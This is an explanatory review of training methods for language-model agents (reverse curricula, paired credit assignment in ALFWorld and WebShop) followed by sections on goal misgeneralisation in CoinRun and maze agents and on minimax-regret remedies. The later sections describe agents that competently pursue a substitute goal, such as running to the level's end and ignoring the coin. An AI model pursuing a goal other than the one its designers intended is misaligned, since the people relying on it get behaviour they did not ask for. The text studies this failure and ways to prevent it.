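A language-model agent issues a command to an outside environment, reads the result and chooses the next command, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem changes only its own text. Researchers often train such agents in two simulated environments, ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, the agent moves through a household described in text and carries out tasks such as chilling an apple and putting it on the counter. In WebShop, it searches a shop with over 1.1 million products and has to buy one that fits a customer's instructions.

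WebShop scores each purchase from 0 to 100. *Act First, Reason Later* (2026) explains that a purchase earns partial credit for matching the requested features, options and price, weighted by how well the product type matches, and that buying nothing scores 0. Only a score of 100 counts as a success.

Small models rarely succeed without training. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, report a 5.2% success rate on WebShop for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Most of these researchers start from GRPO, usually with groups of eight attempts at the same task. At that success rate, all eight attempts fail in about 65% of groups, so most groups give no learning signal.

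### Restarting from lucky successes

*CRPS* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes a method that stores an agent's successful attempts as demonstrations and starts new episodes from states partway through them. A controller adjusts how much of the task is left according to the agent's ability, so that some episodes succeed and others fail. The method needs no demonstrations from a person or a stronger model, but the agent must first succeed at least once by itself.

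Zhang and Yang report that CRPS outperformed both ordinary GRPO and simple replay of past experience in ALFWorld and WebShop. Fewer groups of attempts had outcomes too similar to learn from, which was the purpose of the method.

CRPS improved on GRPO more in ALFWorld than in WebShop. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Du and colleagues report success rates of 83.0% for CRPS and 72.8% for GRPO in ALFWorld, and 61.0% and 56.8% in WebShop. The average WebShop score was lower with CRPS, at 73.0 against 75.8, even though more purchases were exactly right. Since every success scores 100, the unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 31 points with CRPS and 44 with GRPO.

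### Which action deserved the reward?

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. This works well when an episode begins three actions from the end, because a success is then good evidence for all three, but less well when thirty actions remain. If an agent correctly picks up an apple but then finishes the task only half the time, training on each failed attempt makes picking up the apple less likely, although the mistake came later. The correct action still gets more credit than the alternatives on average, but it takes more attempts for the difference to show. Credit therefore becomes harder to assign as a reverse curriculum moves the start back.

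Du and colleagues noticed that a new start can be far from the goal but only a few actions from a state the agent can already handle. They define the agent's *capability region* as the states from which it succeeds with at least a set probability, 60% for ALFWorld and 78% for WebShop. They then split each attempt into an opening, which should bring the agent into this region, and a continuation, which should finish the task from there.

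Their method requires a demonstration, which they call a *reference*, for every training task. The first stage of training works as follows:

1. The program puts the agent into a state on the reference, at first just before the last action.
2. From this state, the agent tries eight openings of up to five actions each.
3. The program groups openings that consist of the same actions, even if the model's written reasoning differs. From each distinct endpoint, the agent tries twice to finish the task.
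4. The program credits the openings by comparing their endpoints, and the continuations by comparing those from the same endpoint.
5. When the agent succeeds often enough from this start, the start moves back three actions.

The opening is two actions longer than the shift, so an agent that follows the reference throughout the opening is then two actions past the previous starting point, in a part of the task it has already practised.

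If $\hat V(e)$ is the share of continuations from endpoint $e$ that succeed, and the $n$ openings end at $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the credit for an opening that ends at $e$ is

$$A_{\text{opening}}(e) = \hat V(e) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \hat V(e_k).$$

A continuation's credit is its own reward minus the average reward of the other continuations from the same endpoint.

For example, two of four openings in the apple task might leave the agent at the fridge holding the apple, and the other two might leave it there holding a tomato. One continuation from the apple endpoint succeeds and one fails, so $\hat V = 0.5$. Both continuations from the tomato endpoint fail, so $\hat V = 0$. The average over the four openings is 0.25. The table compares the resulting credits with those from GRPO, which treats each row as a single attempt. The GRPO credits here leave out its division by the standard deviation.

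| Endpoint and continuation | Reward | Credit for the whole attempt | Credit for the opening | Credit for the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, first | 1 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +1 |
| Apple, second | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −1 |
| Tomato, first | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Tomato, second | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

In the second row, ordinary credit discourages picking up the apple because of a later mistake. The paired method encourages picking it up and discourages only the continuation. In the last two rows, the paired method discourages picking up the tomato but neither encourages nor discourages the continuations, since they did equally well.

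Two continuations give only a rough estimate of how promising an endpoint is. If the agent's true success rate is 60% from one endpoint and 40% from another, the worse endpoint will look better in about 18% of comparisons, and the two will look equal in about 35%. The errors average out over many updates, but each update is noisy.

The method adds no shaping reward. An opening gains credit only when attempts from its endpoint succeed more often than average, so the agent cannot earn credit by adding steps that only look useful. For the same reason, both credits are zero if every continuation fails, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that progress can then stall.

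When the agent can solve most training tasks from their real starts, training moves to a forward stage. Every episode then begins at the real start, and the agent's own openings lead it to states that may not be on the reference, which prepares it for what happens after it leaves the reference. The openings are five actions long at first and grow by three whenever the number of distinct endpoints stops changing. Tao and colleagues also followed a reverse stage with a forward one, but their aim was to cover more starting positions for a robot.

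### How much each part helped

The table shows the success rates, in percent, that Du and colleagues list. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| CRPS | 83.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
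| Du and colleagues | 90.1 | 80.2 | 96.1 | 82.6 |

They also removed parts of the method, using the smaller model in WebShop:

| Stages | Paired credit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse only | none | 68.8% |
| Reverse and forward | none | 74.7% |
| Reverse and forward | reverse stage only | 76.6% |
| Reverse and forward | both stages | 80.2% |

An agent trained with only the reverse stage and ordinary credit had a higher success rate than the one listed for GiGPO. Adding the forward stage raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points without changing how the agent assigned credit, and using paired credit in both stages added another 5.5.

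This suggests that the reverse stage produced much of the gain, but no experiment removes it. Du and colleagues did not test paired credit with training from the real start throughout, and they took the GRPO, CRPS and GiGPO figures from earlier papers. GRPO and GiGPO also had no references to learn from. Some of the 12-point difference between GRPO and the reverse-only agent may therefore come from the references or from other differences in training. The number of tasks per update may be one such difference, since Du and colleagues give it as 16 in their description of the experiments but 32 in their list of settings.

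The borrowed figures are at least repeatable. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reran two of the methods with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. GRPO reached 56.8% in WebShop, the same as the borrowed figure, and 75.8% in ALFWorld, 3 points above the borrowed figure. GiGPO reached 85.5% in ALFWorld, about a point below its borrowed figure. A new method in the same experiments, ProGPO, matched the 90.1% of Du and colleagues in ALFWorld but reached only 71.5% in WebShop. The advantage of the reverse-to-forward method is therefore much clearer in WebShop than in ALFWorld.

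Results are also hard to compare across papers because researchers use different versions of the test. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) reports that the default ALFWorld environment gives the agent incomplete observations. The researchers added the agent's location and the objects it was holding to each observation and reran GRPO and GiGPO. Du and colleagues tested on ALFWorld's "seen" tasks, which resemble those in training, while *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) used the held-out "unseen" tasks. A 96.1% success rate on seen tasks doesn't show how well the agent would do in an unfamiliar house.

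The published margins of error for the new method come from testing one trained model three times, each time on 128 randomly chosen tasks, so they don't show how much the result would change if someone repeated the training. In WebShop, the smaller model's success rate had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across these tests, and the choice of tasks alone would produce about 3. The 1.9 points gained from adding paired credit to the reverse stage could therefore easily be noise.

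### Narrowing around the reference

An agent that practises along a recorded route may become reliable on that route and stop trying anything else. Du and colleagues measured this in WebShop by counting the distinct endpoints among the eight openings in each group:

| Part of training | Average number of distinct endpoints |
|---|---|
| Early reverse stage | 4.08 |
| Late reverse stage | 2.21 |
| Early forward stage | 6.68 |
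| Late forward stage | 4.92 |

Late in the reverse stage, all eight openings ended at the same point in 46% of groups. Early in the forward stage, 66% of groups had at least seven different endpoints. Du and colleagues conclude that the reverse stage gives the agent a small set of states it can handle reliably, and that the forward stage then expands this set.

Longer openings might explain some of the rise, since they give the agent more chances to do something different. For a rough estimate of how much, suppose the agent takes its usual action with the same probability at every step, and each departure leads to its own endpoint. An average of 2.21 endpoints from five-action openings then means that about 97% of its actions are the usual ones. At that rate, the average would rise to about 2.8 with eight-action openings, 3.4 with eleven, and 4.1 with 15, the longest episode WebShop allows.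 The forward stage also begins with five-action openings, the same length as before. Length alone is therefore unlikely to account for a rise to 6.68.

But the agent may not have become more exploratory either, because the result also depends on how endpoints are counted. Two openings count as different whenever their actions differ, even if they lead to the same page. In the forward stage, the agent starts every episode before the search and writes its own search terms, so two searches that differ by one word produce two endpoints even if they return the same products. Episodes that begin after the reference's search don't have this source of variety. To separate these explanations, researchers could take agents from the end of the reverse stage and from the forward stage, start both at the beginning of the same tasks, and compare openings of equal length.

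The fall from 4.08 to 2.21 is harder to attribute to length, because the limit on openings stayed at five actions throughout the reverse stage. However, some narrowing is normal in any successful training. In ALFWorld, Du and colleagues compared paired credit with ordinary GRPO on the same tasks, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The number of endpoints per update that only one opening reached fell from about 72 to 24.6 with GRPO, and from about 70 to 48.7 with paired credit. GRPO strengthens every action in a successful attempt, which may make later openings follow the same route. Paired credit can also favour several endpoints at once if the agent can finish from all of them.

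By the end of that comparison, the agent with paired credit reached more endpoints from which every observed continuation succeeded, 68.0 per update against 55.5 for GRPO. Part of this difference may come from the measurement, because paired credit always tests an endpoint with two continuations, while GRPO averaged 3.7 by then. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, two continuations both succeed 81% of the time, but four all succeed only 66%.

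### The cost in environment steps

Du and colleagues report a higher success rate than the baselines for the same number of environment steps, even though their method tests each endpoint twice. It also generally used fewer steps per update, with occasional spikes. Early in the reverse stage, episodes are short because they begin near the end of the task. Later, the narrowing to an average of 2.21 endpoints means that each group requires only about 4.4 continuations, whereas GRPO makes eight full attempts.

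Early in the forward stage, 6.68 endpoints can require up to 13 continuations. Du and colleagues suggest that the work required doesn't rise in proportion because the agent has already learned to finish without wandering.

These counts include only the steps in which the model chose an action. They leave out the work of producing the references and any steps needed to replay a reference until the environment reaches the right state. A simulated shop is easy to restore, but an agent may not be able to undo a real order.

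### Other tests with recorded attempts

*From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) reports a less favourable result in ALFWorld, using starting points taken from a stronger model's attempts. The table shows the agents' average success rate over eight tries and how many tasks they solved at least once in those tries.

| Training | Average success | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO from the real start | 63.55% | 87.34% |
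| GRPO after replaying part of the teacher's attempt | 52.62% | 80.00% |
| The same, but also training on the replayed actions | 70.31% | 94.50% |

Starting partway through a successful attempt made the agent worse than ordinary GRPO unless it also learned from the actions that led there. This fits the concern that a model whose first steps are always supplied won't learn to start tasks itself. Imitating the teacher's attempts first and then training with ordinary reinforcement learning could produce models that are more reliable on average than any of the three. Du and colleagues did not test this, although their reference attempts would have allowed it.

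Moving the start can also help when the reward isn't sparse. In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to match a larger teacher model, which provided guidance at every turn. When the agents began at the real start, their mistakes accumulated and led to states where the teacher's guidance was unreliable. The success rates of the two smallest Qwen3 agents fell almost to zero.

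Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first replays most of a teacher's successful attempt and lets the student finish, then gradually hands over more of the task. The second begins at the real start but stops the episode after a few actions, then gradually allows more. They report that this approach improved performance by up to 18 points over ordinary training of the same kind and cut training time by up to 32%. Because the second remedy never starts the student near the goal, short episodes probably account for much of the benefit. But that remedy depends on the teacher's guidance, since with a sparse reward, an episode that stops after a few actions would almost never earn anything.

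*Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) builds on the first remedy. Its method hands one more action over to the student every five updates, whether or not the student is ready.

*Save, Load and Learn* (Li, Wang and He, 2026) describes a reverse curriculum for agents with long, very difficult tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), an earlier report on the same work, shows one hard training task on which the agent failed every time from the real start but produced useful attempts with the reverse curriculum.

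The report also calls the method computationally inefficient when it works through every part of the recording in turn, and suggests looking for the parts that matter most instead. If an agent usually succeeds when it starts just after a group of actions but seldom when it starts just before them, those actions are a crucial step, and training can begin there. In the apple task, the agent might practise choosing between the apple and the tomato many times and skip most of the walk to the fridge.

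## CoinRun and goals learned from where things are placed

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. If the goal is in the same place in every training episode, an agent that heads for that place earns the same reward as one that heads for the goal, and the two behave differently only when the goal moves.

An agent shows *goal misgeneralisation* when, in a new situation, it competently pursues something other than the goal that training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders about. It also differs from the case of the circling bicycle, where the agent collected plenty of the reward its designers had specified. An agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on its training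 reward once the situation changes, so correcting that reward would not help.

A level with the goal in a new place is a start that training did not include, so this result is consistent with the argument that moving the start does not change the optimal policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere, and proves that training in an environment with this ambiguity may result in goal misgeneralisation.

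### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin.

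An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, which makes success rates misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on a proposed remedy, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent ran straight past coins that were not in its way. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. To account for accidental contact, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level.

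Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour on the test levels, and larger shares helped more. Without this change, the coin was always at the end of the level, even though the 100,000 training levels had varied layouts. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

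The original agents might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to move right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. But PPO also trains a second output, the *critic*, which estimates the return from each state, and the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. The same training had therefore produced two substitutes for the coin in one agent, with moving right guiding its actions and the wall determining its critic's values.

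A maze experiment isolates the effect of placement more cleanly. In the original game, a mouse looks for cheese placed at a random spot in a maze. Langosco and colleagues changed only the placement, always putting the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese for the test, the mouse still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region at that corner, enlarging the region from one training run to the next. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they relied on location until the region was quite large. A little variation was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze, so a share of varied levels that is safe for one task may not be safe for another.

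Telling a wrong goal from mere clumsiness is easy to do by eye in these games but harder in general. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first is the probability that an agent pursuing a goal would take this path, averaged over possible goals $R$. The second is the probability that an agent without a goal would take it, averaged over fixed rules $d$ that map observations to actions. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. If the reward is low and the first probability is higher than the second, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a test on a 20 by 20 grid, the calculated probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 for generated paths that led reliably to the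 goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Another option is to train a policy that a person can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same cells. The policy solved the task consistently, but anyone reading its decisions could see that it had not learned to look for the goal.

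### From a fixed coin to starts near the goal

In CoinRun, the agent started every level at the left, far from the coin, and the researchers varied the coin's position. This is not a reverse curriculum, so any lesson for reverse curricula is an inference.

The curriculum of Florensa and colleagues begins with starts near a single known goal state, so every rewarded episode in the early rounds ends in the same location, with the same surroundings. If the starts come from one demonstration, the agent also approaches the goal from the same direction every time. Any of these features predicts the reward as well as the goal itself does, so the agent could learn to pursue one of them instead.

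Varying the starts removes only some of these substitutes. If the starts surround the goal, "move right" fails from half of them. A reverse curriculum that spreads in every direction should therefore be safer in this respect than CoinRun, where the agent always starts to the left of the coin. But "go to this place" works from every start as long as the goal stays put, so only moving the goal can rule it out. Random starts along the CoinRun level would have changed little, because nearly all of them would still have been to the left of the coin.

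Experiments on varied starts support the first half of this. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, used a small cross-shaped world with the goal in the centre. The four training versions each had a different background colour and starting arm. An agent that took the shortest route always saw each colour with the same correct move, such as "down" on a red background. It mastered all four versions but failed when the background was a new colour. The researchers then began each episode with a random number of exploratory steps and trained the agent only from where it ended up. The agent now saw every colour in every arm, and it succeeded on the new background.

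The first agent's failure was one of capability, since it did not competently pursue another goal. The method is also less reliable in richer games. *Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier paper on the same idea, reports mixed results on Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun, perhaps because the exploratory steps did not reach interesting new starting points.

An agent can also create a misleading pattern by always taking the same route. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a maze where a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two exits gives the reward. The trained agent goes up after green and down after purple, so its position identifies the right exit and it no longer needs to remember the signal. Agents that patches of ice pushed from one path to the other could no longer choose the correct exit. A curriculum that moves the start back along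 one recording could encourage such habits. Starting some episodes on the upper path after a purple signal should discourage them.

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent with a near-goal curriculum, moved the goal and then checked what the agent pursues. In the closest work, some agents in the point maze learned to succeed from only one side of the goal, and West and colleagues warned about over-fitting to one known goal but did not test for it. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, point out that the starts generated in each round may be biased and make the policy overfit. They trained several agents in parallel and periodically exchanged their critics. This improved performance and convergence, which is evidence about how well the agents learned the task but not about which goal they learned.

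Researchers could test this directly by fixing the goal in one place and training one agent with a reverse curriculum and another from ordinary starts until both succeed equally often. They could then move the goal and count how often each agent goes to the old location. Without the second agent, the experiment would show only the effect of a fixed goal, which is already known.

### Whether later training corrects the first lesson

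The inference would fail if later training varied the goal's position as well as the starting positions. The agent would then lose reward whenever it went to the old location, and the CoinRun results suggest that a small share of episodes with a moved goal can have a large effect.

But a preference learned in an early stage of training can persist through later stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes, then trained most of them again on a second object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Afterwards they put pairs of objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Agents still preferred features of the first object, even when the second object had neither its colour nor its shape. For example, one agent trained on a blue object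 and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects.

When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. If locations work the same way, this is the more worrying result for a reverse curriculum, because the goal's location is the same in every stage. Each stage would strengthen the agent's preference for that location and leave it less reason to learn what the goal looks like.

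Brown and Young tested colours and shapes, not locations or starts near the goal, and they trained only one agent for each combination. In these comparisons, the second stage contained only the new object, so agents lost no reward by still preferring the old one. Later training that moves the goal would penalise the old habit directly.

They also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 77.3% for a version given only the last stage and 87.1% for a version given both stages but not their order. Order therefore mattered little overall, and what an agent encounters in training seems to matter more than when, although order could matter a good deal when the two objects shared a feature.

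### Choosing levels by regret

If a few levels with the goal in an unusual place can correct the error, a training program could search for such levels and use them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this idea in theory and in grid worlds in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the substitute goal there can miss a substantial part of the true reward.

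Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets 0 in those levels and 1 in the rest, so its average return is only 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best, it can produce this mouse. If the cheese is then outside the corner in 90% of real levels, the mouse's average return there is 0.9 below the best possible. The first theorem in the paper generalises this example: if the share of levels that distinguish the substitute goal from the intended one is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, some acceptable policy pursues the substitute. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

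The remedy uses *regret*, the amount by which a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return on a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta).$$

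The mouse that runs to the corner has a regret of about 1 on every level where the cheese is not on its path, however rare those levels are. A policy that can observe the whole level can in principle be optimal on all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum loses at most 0.02 on any level, and therefore on any mix of levels. This guarantee is the second theorem, and unlike Kakade and Langford's bound, it does not depend on how often each situation occurs in training.

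The guarantee holds only for levels the program can generate, and only if the reward is correct on them. It also requires training to come close to the minimax policy, which training with practical methods does not always do.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three mazes of 15 by 15 cells. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and included 0 and 100% for comparison. The table shows roughly what share was needed by ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix.

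| Maze | True goal | Substitute | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, agents scored well in training but competently pursued the substitute goal in the test. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish maze.

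The regret-based programs store levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on those. PLR can only reuse levels already drawn from the ordinary mix, while ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the corner maze, every regret-based version learned the true goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed 10%. The best version, ACCEL with exact regret values, succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

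Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return on each level, which the researchers computed with a path-finding program. That is feasible in a small maze but not in most tasks. A practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from its highest return so far. If the agent has never done well on a level, this estimate is close to zero even though the true regret is large. In the keys maze, where distinguishing levels have many keys and few chests, agents seldom earned a high return by chance. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than ordinary training.

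The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the program to find. When there were none to start with, PLR had none to reuse, and ACCEL's standard changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could do so, such as moving the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL could prevent the error even with a starting share of zero, but a person still has to decide that the program may move the cheese.

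Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. Their replacement found such levels more reliably and led to better general performance, especially in larger environments. These results don't establish whether it also prevents agents from learning a substitute goal.

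*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by *learnability*, which is highest where the agent succeeds some of the time, instead of estimating regret. The sampler that helped a robot screw a nut onto a bolt works similarly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had studied whether selecting by learnability protects against goal misgeneralisation. It may not, because a mouse that always runs to the corner never finds cheese that is off its path, so a level with such cheese has the highest regret but the lowest learnability. Random actions will sometimes lead the mouse to the cheese, and this may be enough to return the level to training if the program keeps testing it.

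A reverse curriculum that discards starts with a success rate below 10% has the same weakness. Dropping those starts makes sense while the agent is still learning to reach the goal at all, because constant failure provides no learning signal and an untrained agent has high regret almost everywhere. Once the agent is competent, constant failure after the goal is moved may mean that it has learned the wrong goal. Moving the goal a short distance at first, and farther as the agent succeeds, would give it some successes to learn from.
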